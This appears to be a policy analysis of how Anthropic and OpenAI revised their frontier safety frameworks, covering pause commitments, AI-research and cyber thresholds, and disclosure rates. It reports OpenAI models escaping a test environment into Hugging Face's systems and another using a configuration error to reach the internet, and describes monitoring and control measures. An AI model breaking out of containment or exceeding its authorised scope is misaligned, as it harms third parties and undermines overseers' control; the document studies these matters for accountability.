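Kaplan's remark and Karnofsky's account both make clear that there was commercial pressure too. Anthropic has since raised $65 billion from investors and filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, and an open-ended promise to stop work would have been awkward in both cases. That does not show that investors asked for the change. Anthropic also described an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which officials put competitiveness and growth first. It could therefore expect little federal help in making rivals pause as well, though Karnofsky said that this was not new and had not prompted the revision.

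As before, the board decided whether to approve the change, and the Trust was only consulted. Anthropic did not publish the Trust's advice or say whether anyone had objected.

### Openly argued, and still a moved goalpost

Anthropic was unusually candid, but it still appears to have withdrawn the commitment largely because keeping it would have restricted the company, which counts as goalpost shifting under the definition used here. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels because their requirements were so hard to meet alone.

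One test of the company's reasons is whether each would still apply if the safeguards were easy to implement. Ambiguous test results would still be ambiguous, so that reason supports a recalibration. The argument from competition would no longer apply, because a developer that could protect its models without slowing down would lose nothing to its rivals. That argument is about how hard the rule is to follow and doesn't dispute that the safeguards are needed. Anthropic in effect agrees that they are, since it still recommends them to everyone.

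Two facts count in the company's favour. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before the results for Opus 4.6, so those results can't have started it. Anthropic also had less conspicuous options, such as defining the ASL-4 safeguards so leniently that it was sure to meet them, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

So a developer can argue openly for loosening a commitment and still be shifting the goalposts. Anthropic's openness is a good answer to a charge of deceit. Whether the change was wise depends on whether a careful developer does more good by staying at the frontier than by stopping, and Anthropic has an enormous stake in the answer.

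### The count and the scoring sheet

Anthropic was less candid about the details. Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2 and found that only nine survived without a material change. Of the revision's 86 material changes, 56 loosened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere, four tightened one, and 26 added one. Anthropic clearly announced 28 of the 86 changes, mentioned 31 only in general terms, and did not identify 27. The silent revision rate is therefore 67% (58 of 86) on the strict measure, which counts changes mentioned only in general terms as silent, and 31% (27 of 86) on the lenient one, which does not.

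Anthropic published redlines with version 2.2 and from version 3.1 onwards, but not with version 3.0, a much larger rewrite. The changelog entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to the announcement. In the announcement, Anthropic explains at length why it loosened its unilateral commitments, but never plainly says that it is dropping a promise to pause.

Anthropic did not identify some important changes. It had promised to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, with cyberattacks as the only entry, but Version 3.0 has no such list. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the company did not say so. Zhu also found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document without saying in the announcement where they had gone.

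| Change | Timing | Direction | Approval | Reasons | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral commitment to pause withdrawn | Fail | Fail | Partial | Partial | Pass |
| State-resistant security becomes an industry recommendation | Fail | Fail | Partial | Partial | Pass |
| List of capabilities under assessment, including cyberattacks, removed | Fail | Fail | Partial | Fail | Fail |
| Security-audit commitments moved to another document | Fail | Fail | Partial | Fail | Fail |
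| Risk Reports and roadmap added | Fail | Pass | Partial | Partial | Pass |

The timing marks follow the rule used for the earlier revisions. The mark for the pause is weak evidence, because no model is known to have reached the thresholds that would have triggered it. The reasons for withdrawing the pause earn only a partial mark because outsiders can't check the account of distorted assessments, and because the argument from competition applied equally in 2023, when METR included it in its original proposal.

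Anthropic's removal of the cyber entry has drawn far less criticism than its withdrawal of the commitment to pause, and it weakened a much smaller promise. But the removal is harder to judge because Anthropic gave no argument for it.

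## Anthropic, 2023–2026: the threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic worries about AI that can do AI research because such AI could make every other danger arrive sooner and leave less time to build safeguards. The company's policy has had a threshold for this ability, or for a precursor of it, since 2023, and five of the policy's eight revisions changed the threshold's wording. Over the same period, Anthropic's models went from falling short on tasks that take an expert a few hours to leading a quarter of the company's research, by Anthropic's estimate.

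### Six wordings

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A "50% aggregate success rate" on a set of autonomy tasks, each taking an expert about two to eight hours |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at ...", or to "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds with different safeguards |
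| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or "double the rate of progress" that Anthropic would expect if AI did not contribute significantly to the research |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, except that progress must also be double "the fastest rate of extended progress" seen without such help |

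Versions 2.2, 3.2 and 3.3 left the threshold alone.

In October 2024, Anthropic turned the 2023 autonomy test into a checkpoint and kept its two-to-eight-hour tasks as a quick way to rule out that a model had reached the new research threshold. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to do a wide range of such programming tasks could not do a researcher's whole job either, so staff had to test for the full threshold only once a model reached the checkpoint. This worked well while models failed the tasks, as they did then, but a pass would be little evidence that a model could do the whole job. For the job itself, the policy set no pass mark and referred only to "performance on representative tasks".

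Anthropic quantified the second ability, dramatic acceleration, as two years of progress in one. To estimate a normal year's progress, it multiplied three estimates of yearly gains between 2018 and 2024: 4.2-fold from computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements made after training. The result is about 35-fold a year. Two years of progress is therefore 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

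That number was less certain than it looked, because the third factor was an informal estimate. If that factor were 2, the threshold would be about 550-fold, and if it were 4, about 2,200-fold. The calculation also used "the world's most capable model", whoever built it, and counted growth whether or not AI had caused it.

The split in March 2025 changed the safeguards more than the definitions. In version 2.0, either ability required at least ASL-3 security, and Anthropic expected to also need protection against theft by states, especially for dramatic acceleration. After the split, only dramatic acceleration required that protection. A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job needed ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic's changelog describes this as "additional detail"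 on the safeguards, which is true but omits that the company had dropped its expectation of needing protection against state theft at the lower threshold.

### When the tests stopped helping

A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish models below the threshold from those above it. By the time of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, much of Anthropic's automated testing for AI research was saturated, and the company relied increasingly on staff surveys and on judgement.

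Anthropic did not want to rely on such subjective assessments alone when it decided in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 fell below the entry-level threshold. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the Opus 4.6 report along with its decision. That report covered much of what an affirmative case would have had to address.

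Researchers who use a model every day notice failures that tests miss, so their opinions are evidence. But they work for the company and may know what a "yes" would trigger. The phrase "fully automate" also makes it easy to answer "no", since a respondent need only think of one duty the model handles badly. Anthropic could reduce these problems by having outside researchers compare several weeks of work by the model and by junior staff without knowing which was which.

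When no test is decisive, the outcome depends more on who makes the judgement. In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic of the October 2024 version objected that the chief executive was "hugely incentivized" to deploy models. Another participant replied that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would only approve or reject a written argument that a model was below the threshold. Requiring a written argument offers some protection when the argument rests on test scores, which can clearly show that it is wrong, but less when it rests on a survey.

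### What a doubled pace means

In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold and kept the higher one, including its 2018–2024 baseline. It also widened the general description to cover AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now it tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess.

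Readers soon pointed out that the new wording was ambiguous. It could mean that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast, or only that researchers were twice as productive. The second is much easier to reach, because research also depends on computing power, and doubling researchers' work need not double progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settles this in favour of the first meaning. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the pace would contain two years of such progress, for an 81-fold gain. These figures are only illustrative, so they do not replace the old estimate of about 1,000-fold.

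The revision also did three things that go beyond settling the ambiguity:

- It replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the pace Anthropic would expect today if AI were not contributing significantly to research.
- It required that AI plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- It added a second way to cross the threshold, by replacing the whole research staff at no more than about five times the cost.

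Anthropic described the new definition in its version history as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's own changelog, it called the changes "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold. It did not mention the new baseline in either place, although that change most affects whether outsiders can check the result. Outsiders can at least try to estimate how fast AI improved between 2018 and 2024, but not how fast it would be improving now without automated researchers. Google DeepMind had dropped a similar fixed baseline the previous September.

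Readers could find the new baseline in the redline. Zhu traced all 61 commitments from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, four weakenings and one addition. The redline marked all five, but a reader who relied on the two prose accounts would have missed two, neither of them about the research threshold. One changed how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, which the changelog mentioned without saying whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. The other changed the comparison that decides whether a Risk Report must cover an internal model, and neither account mentioned it.

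### The question behind the July revision

Discussion had raised the question of whether a model has crossed the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI's help. In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that it has not, because AI's contribution might only keep offsetting whatever is slowing progress, without leading to acceleration. Anthropic added the second baseline, measured over at least three generations of models. It also now requires that the trend "seems likely to lead" to even greater acceleration, where version 3.1 required only that it "could".

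An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose capabilities improved by an average of 8 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and by 10 a year during the fastest extended period. The easy improvements have since run out, so progress would now be 6 points a year without AI, but it is 13 with AI's help.

| Version | Pace needed | Is 13 points a year enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 16, double the 2018–2024 average | No |
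| 3.1 | 12, double today's pace without AI | Yes, if the other conditions hold |
| 3.4 | 20, double the fastest earlier pace | No |

Version 3.1 was the strictest of the three policies, so Anthropic did not loosen the threshold at every step. But the July change can only make the threshold harder to reach. Any model that meets the new test for acceleration would also have met the April one, but a model could meet the April test without meeting the new one.

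### The older wordings applied to the 2026 evidence

Two findings from September 2026 give the best public evidence of how close Anthropic's models were to the threshold. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

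These findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work without using any human time, the same staff could finish about 35% more in total (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35), which is well short of double. To double the total, Claude would also have to make people about 48% faster at the remaining 74%. Even then, progress might not double, because computing power also limits it.

| Wording | Verdict on the 2026 evidence | Reason |
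|---|---|---|
| Half of a set of two-to-eight-hour tasks (1.0) | Almost certainly met | Claude leads a quarter of the research at a leading AI company |
| An entry-level researcher's whole job (2.0 to 2.2) | Cannot be decided | The 26% is a share of all research work and does not show whether Claude can do any one job completely |
| Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one (2.0 to 3.0) | Cannot be decided | Doubling an average pace is easier than doubling the fastest pace, which is what the current wording requires |
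| Replacing the whole research staff (3.1 to 3.4) | Almost certainly not met | Claude does not lead 74% of the work, and people supervise the rest |
| Double today's pace without AI (3.1) | Cannot be decided | Outsiders cannot observe that pace, and Anthropic now also applies a second baseline |
| Double the fastest earlier pace as well (3.4) | Not met, according to Anthropic | The Opus 5.5 card found no sustained doubling attributable to AI |

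Whether Claude meets the old entry-level threshold depends on how the research it leads is distributed among staff. Suppose junior researchers do a fifth of the company's research. Claude would probably meet the threshold if it led all of their work and a little of everyone else's, but it would not if it led about a quarter of each person's work. Anthropic could resolve the question by separately publishing Claude's share of the work in junior roles.

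In versions 2.0 to 2.2, an undecided result counted as a crossing. For the entry-level threshold, this would have added little burden, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and was already writing about sabotage. For the dramatic acceleration threshold, the burden would have been enormous, because that threshold required protection against theft by states. Anthropic may well have internal data that would have ruled out a crossing of that threshold, but the old policy would have required it to show this. In versions 3.1 to 3.4, the threshold is met only "if we determine" that it is.

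### A better measure, or a line moved out of reach?

There is a good case that the current wording tracks the danger more closely. Anthropic fears a loop in which AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. A model could do every junior researcher's job without starting that loop if the company were limited by computing power or a shortage of good ideas. The older wording could also raise a false alarm. If developers tripled their spending on chips, the world's best model might make two years of progress in one year without any help from AI. The current wording excludes that case by requiring AI to be a substantial cause of the speedup.

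The entry-level job was also an awkward standard. As Claude takes over routine work, Anthropic will presumably give its junior staff harder work, so the job a model must automate keeps changing. A company could in theory automate everything its junior researchers did in 2024 and still truthfully report that no model could do the job its junior researchers do now.

The opposing case begins with the order of events. In February, Anthropic said it was finding the lower threshold increasingly hard to rule out, and two weeks later it published a policy without that threshold. The bar for replacing people rose from one junior researcher to the entire research staff. In July, after Claude's share of the research had been growing for months, the company ruled out one way of crossing the remaining threshold. That possibility may not have been hypothetical, since steady progress with a growing contribution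 from AI is roughly what one would expect early in automation.

The current wording also gives little warning. By the time the doubled pace of progress has lasted long enough to confirm, the models doing the research may be several generations ahead. Anthropic can act sooner because the threshold also covers a doubling it expects, but the decision then depends, again, on its own forecast.

Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic no longer commits to producing the affirmative case, though its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis. They called the remaining threshold "a very high bar". That threshold also determines when the promises to delay apply and when outsiders must review a heavily redacted report. A model that is hard to distinguish from a junior researcher now triggers neither the promises nor the review.

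Anthropic partly filled the gap with version 3.0's sabotage threshold, which requires only "moderate" autonomy and so is probably reached earlier. The reports it promises at that point cover much of the affirmative case's subject, but the company no longer guarantees the argument for safety.

Anthropic's case is therefore strongest for the threshold it kept and weakest for dropping the entry-level one. A measure of runaway acceleration does not make an earlier warning redundant. Since version 3.0, the policy has said that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements. The entry-level threshold was already an earlier one with mild requirements, and Anthropic could have repaired it, for instance by tying it to the job description as it stood in 2024. Dropping it looks more like goalpost shifting than either later change does, although Anthropic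 had so little to lose by keeping it that the company may simply have been tidying the policy.

### The scoring sheet for the research threshold

The change from autonomy test to checkpoint already has its marks under October 2024. The sheet below covers the later changes.

| Change | Timing | Direction | Approval | Reasons | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold split into two, with different safeguards (2.1) | Fail | Partial | Partial | Fail | Partial |
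| Entry-level threshold and its affirmative case dropped (3.0) | Fail | Fail | Partial | Fail | Fail |
| Doubling measured against today's pace without AI (3.1) | Fail | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Doubling must also exceed the fastest earlier pace (3.4) | Fail | Fail | Partial | Partial | Pass |

The timing and approval marks follow the rules used for Anthropic's earlier revisions.

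Version 3.0 fails on reasons because Anthropic explained only in general terms that capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its announcement gave an example from biology and did not mention the removal of the entry-level threshold. The July change passes on disclosure because Anthropic described the exact situation that would no longer count. Anthropic also gave a specific reason, but outsiders cannot test it without the company's estimates of progress with and without AI. If Anthropic published both estimates in each Risk Report, readers could apply the April and July wordings themselves and see whether the difference ever changed the result.

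## OpenAI, 2026: cyber thresholds reached while the framework was being rewritten

OpenAI's models reached both of the company's cyber thresholds in 2026, High in February and Critical in September. Its framework's text had not changed since April 2025, so each time OpenAI had to decide what the wording required. In February it chose the less demanding reading. In September it declared that a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold, after slowing the model's development for several weeks without fully stopping it.

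### A rule that moved without an edit

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026, was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence of High capability and describes the launch as "activating the associated safeguards".

At this level, version 2 requires security controls and protections against outside misuse. It also requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", because a model that can hack its way past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could hide every other danger. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said a model needs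 them only if its cyber risk comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long stretches without direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The quoted phrase does appear in the framework, which sets out its thresholds in a table with one column for the risk and another for the required safeguards. "In conjunction with" is in the risk column, and the safeguards column contains no such condition. OpenAI can reasonably argue from the rule's purpose that a safeguard is unnecessary where the risk it addresses is absent. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Stein-Perlman had also read the rule without the condition. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ten months before any model tested the rule, he noted that cyber was the only category that triggered safeguards of this kind.

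The choice of reading matters when it is unclear whether a model can act autonomously. Version 2 already lets OpenAI use "lack of autonomous capability" as one of its claims to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. On the plain reading, OpenAI would have had to make that case in a Safeguards Report, and the Safety Advisory Group would have decided whether the evidence was sufficient. On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards are not required until a model shows autonomy. The company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxy tests and expert judgement. It therefore resolved its doubts about autonomy in its own favour, although it had treated doubts about the model's cyber skills as a reason for caution.

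The practical difference may have been small, because OpenAI said the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the finding on autonomy. Still, the company had ample time to fix the sentence. In November 2025, in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it predicted that its models would cross the High threshold "in the near future". The next month, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reported that scores on hacking exercises had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November, and that the company was planning as though each new model could be High. OpenAI did not clarify the wording until it published the system card for the model that benefited.

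A comparison of framework versions would show no change here, because OpenAI edited nothing. The system card did disclose the interpretation, but as an explanation of what the rule had always meant. (California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.)

The dispute resumed in July, after two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) cites Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who said that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. His question is fair, but applying the rule as he reads it might still not have prevented the breach, because the rule covers large-scale internal deployment. The models escaped during an evaluation, which OpenAI may not have counted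 as deployment.

### From doubt to designation

Johnston, Calvin and another critic also thought the July breach showed Critical capability. One of the threshold's two tests requires exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems. Johnston thought the breach met this test on a plain reading, but acknowledged that "all severity levels" might demand something worse, such as deep control over an operating system.

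OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this. It later said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High. The other model was unreleased and more capable. OpenAI's three posts on the path to Astra's designation (7 August, 18 August and 1 September) do not explain why the unreleased model fell short of Critical. Astra was not involved in the breach.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
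|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Announced that it would revise its framework, that it had paused some training for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
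| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, with the strongest cyber functions restricted |

OpenAI had substantial evidence for the designation. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of them in training. It built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and during that test Astra found and exploited two other flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. That last result is close to what Johnston had suggested a strict reader might demand.

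The published evidence concerns browser software and an operating system, and OpenAI could have avoided a finding of Critical by arguing that these were too few systems to count as "many". Instead it chose the reading that put Astra over the threshold, the opposite of what it had done in February. But by then it also had less reason to avoid that finding, because it announced in the same post that the safeguards were ready.

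### "Halt further development"

Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards when Astra approached the threshold.

| Stage | What version 2 required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Development, until a Critical standard exists | A halt | Paused Astra work that failed the new controls, continued some training and evaluations, and held back the largest run |
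| Development, under that standard | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Isolated risky work from the internet and monitored all of Astra's use of tools |
| Release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, with published information about them | Judged the safeguards sufficient, described them, and limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers |

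Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company plans to "slow down development" until it has the right safeguards, as the framework requires, but the framework uses the word "halt". The two-week pause doesn't resolve this difference. It covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on models intended for release. OpenAI linked the pause to the Hugging Face breach, so it may have begun before the company had any finding about Astra.

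One possible defence is that Astra did not officially reach Critical until 1 September, and version 2 does not say that doubt triggers the halt. It asks only for additional safeguards when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach the level. But OpenAI also decides when to declare that a model has reached Critical, and if it waits until the safeguards are ready, the halt never applies. OpenAI had been stricter elsewhere. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, says the company had treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. Under that approach, the halt would have started in the first week of August.

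The other defence is that the controls OpenAI announced on 7 August were the missing standard. Those controls, described in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), include isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model weights. If they were the standard, OpenAI could resume any work that met them, which is roughly what it did. But OpenAI did not call them a Critical standard, and the framework's appendices describe safeguards only for High.

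OpenAI came closest to publishing a standard on 1 September, when it wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra for serious cyberattacks and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The post gives no pass mark for either requirement, and no minimum acceptable refusal rate. In tests designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would get past the refusals at least once about 36% of the time (1 − 0.915⁵). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further filters and account monitoring behind the refusals, so outsiders can't work out from these figures whether the whole system was good enough.

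OpenAI did accept slower research and spend computing power on monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also said that a significant number of research jobs remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

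Another weakness of the halt clause is that it appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI is now rewriting. The May document, which OpenAI names as its framework under California law, repeats the Critical cyber definition word for word as "Tier 3" but leaves out the instruction to halt. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and allows continued development when the risk is acceptable. In announcing that document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law.

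### Why OpenAI is rewriting the framework

OpenAI's stated reason was that its models were reaching thresholds mostly drafted in 2023. Axios reported that the company stressed the new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

The document's age explains less than it seems to. OpenAI had revised all its thresholds in April 2025, and the Critical definition still worked well enough to apply when Astra met it. In August 2026 the company lacked a standard for safeguards, a gap it had known about for sixteen months.

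OpenAI gives a better reason in its post. The framework mostly governs model releases, but the breach happened during internal testing. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It now wants a framework that covers training as well as deployment. This reason is specific, and it would have applied even if Astra had tested well below Critical.

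It is less clear who is rewriting the framework. The Financial Times reported in August that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now hold these responsibilities, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

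The disagreement may be partly about what counts as disbanding a team. For the framework, it matters whether anyone still has the job of comparing risks across areas and objecting when a proposed rule is too weak. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes, but OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and decides whether to adopt the changes.

### No successor by December

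OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. On 10 November, the latest entries on its *Safety* newsroom page included no new version, and later news coverage mentions none. So there are no new Critical provisions to compare with the old ones.

Meanwhile, the company kept using the existing scale. On 5 November it gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding and exploiting software flaws, and rated the model Critical. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* (2026) reports that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. In September OpenAI had restricted Astra's advanced cyber functions to a few testers, but two months later it was selling a more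 specialised model to selected outsiders, still without a published Critical standard. Vetting customers is a recognised safeguard under version 2, so the release may well be consistent with its text.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's practice went well beyond its written framework. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This was a more complete stop than any measure it had taken after the Astra finding. It also held back one update, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not stay within its authorised scope as well as OpenAI wanted, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November.

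OpenAI has also begun to require safety cases, which are structured arguments that an activity is safe enough to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, gives early guidelines and states that the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that by November, any research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case. It also describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds.

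These rules are stricter than version 2, and they address the weakness that the breach exposed. But OpenAI has announced them in blog posts, so it could drop them without revising its framework, and an outsider comparing framework versions would not see the change.

OpenAI has also proposed industry-wide capability limits, which may foreshadow its own next thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models. A numerical limit would be harder to reinterpret than the phrase "many hardened systems". But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss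 gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

### The scoring sheet for 2026

The first two rows cover changes in how OpenAI applied its text. The framework itself did not change.

| Change | Timing | Direction | Approval | Reasons | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment safeguards at High read as requiring long-range autonomy (February) | Fail | Fail | Unknown | Partial | Partial |
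| Halt at Critical applied as a partial pause (August) | Fail | Partial | Unknown | Partial | Partial |
| Stricter isolation and monitoring during training (August) | Fail | Pass | Unknown | Pass | Pass |
| Rewritten framework (unpublished) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partial | Unknown |

The partial pause gets a mixed mark for direction because OpenAI let some development continue, although it did act on a doubt when the framework's text did not clearly require it to. The new monitoring passes the test for reasons because the breach was public and explains why OpenAI added the monitoring when it did.

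The February reading looks most like goalpost shifting. It spared OpenAI a duty just when the duty first applied, which the company had expected for months. It could still be an honest misunderstanding, because the people who drafted the table may have meant the condition to apply across the columns. Dated drafting notes from 2025 would help settle whether they did.

The rewrite probably began as recalibration. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model became Critical, and the breach was a strong reason to extend the rules to cover training, regardless of Astra's results. OpenAI announced the work publicly, tightened its practice while the work went on, and declared a threshold met when it could have argued otherwise. A company trying to escape its rules would be unlikely to do all this.

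The new text could still shift the goalposts. OpenAI is writing its Critical standard after releasing Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, so it knows exactly which safeguards they have. A standard that matches those safeguards exactly would be convenient for OpenAI, even if it were also correct. Announcing the rewrite in August did not solve this, because outsiders had no draft to criticise. When OpenAI publishes the new text, it could list any requirements that the two models would have failed, which would show that it had not fitted the standard to them. Readers should also check whether the new text keeps the sentence about halting development.

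## How much developers disclose when they revise, and what the law requires

OpenAI will presumably publish an account of what it changed when it releases its rewritten framework, but past accounts have been incomplete. Zhu compared each of eight revisions with the developer's own account of it and found that someone who read only the account could clearly identify 36% of the material changes. California and the European Union now expect developers to explain their revisions, but neither requires a list of every change.

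### How Zhu counts changes

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that have revised their frameworks. The comparison was made commitment by commitment, where a commitment is any statement in which a developer takes on a practice, whether it writes "must" or only "may". A plain description such as "we test every model" counts as the strongest kind of commitment, because in a policy it means the company always does this. Of the 710 resulting entries, 536 start from a commitment in the older version, and nearly all the rest are commitments that first appear in the newer one.

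A change counts as material if it alters how a commitment binds the developer, for instance by narrowing its scope. This can depend on small differences in wording. Suppose a developer promises to test for dangers "including cyberattacks" and later deletes those two words. Zhu would count the deletion as material because the old wording guaranteed a test for cyberattacks. If the developer had written "such as cyberattacks", the deletion would remove only an example.

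Each material change in an explained revision is then announced, partly announced or silent, and the two rates follow:

- Strict silent revision rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient silent revision rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI announced 18 of the 42 changes in its 2025 revision, partly announced 14 and made 10 silently. The revision's strict rate is therefore (14 + 10) ÷ 42, or 57%, and its lenient rate is 10 ÷ 42, or 24%.

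### The pooled results

| Revision | Material changes | Words in the account | Separate items in it | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 358 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 4,710 | 11 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 1,971 | 12 | 57% | 24% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 14,274 | 3 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 1,353 | 7 | 67% | 42% |
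| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 2,139 | 3 | 71% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 863 | 3 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 291 | 6 | 86% | 62% |
| All eight | 392 | | | 64% | 30% |

The pooled rates exclude xAI, the developer that disclosed least, because it published no accounts to check. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. The pooled rates also exclude Anthropic's five redlined revisions, which Zhu scores as zero because a redline shows every edit.

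The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. A changelog that mentions a section in which five commitments changed may tell readers nothing about a particular one of them. When Zhu counted whole sections and treated a section as announced if any change in it was announced, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

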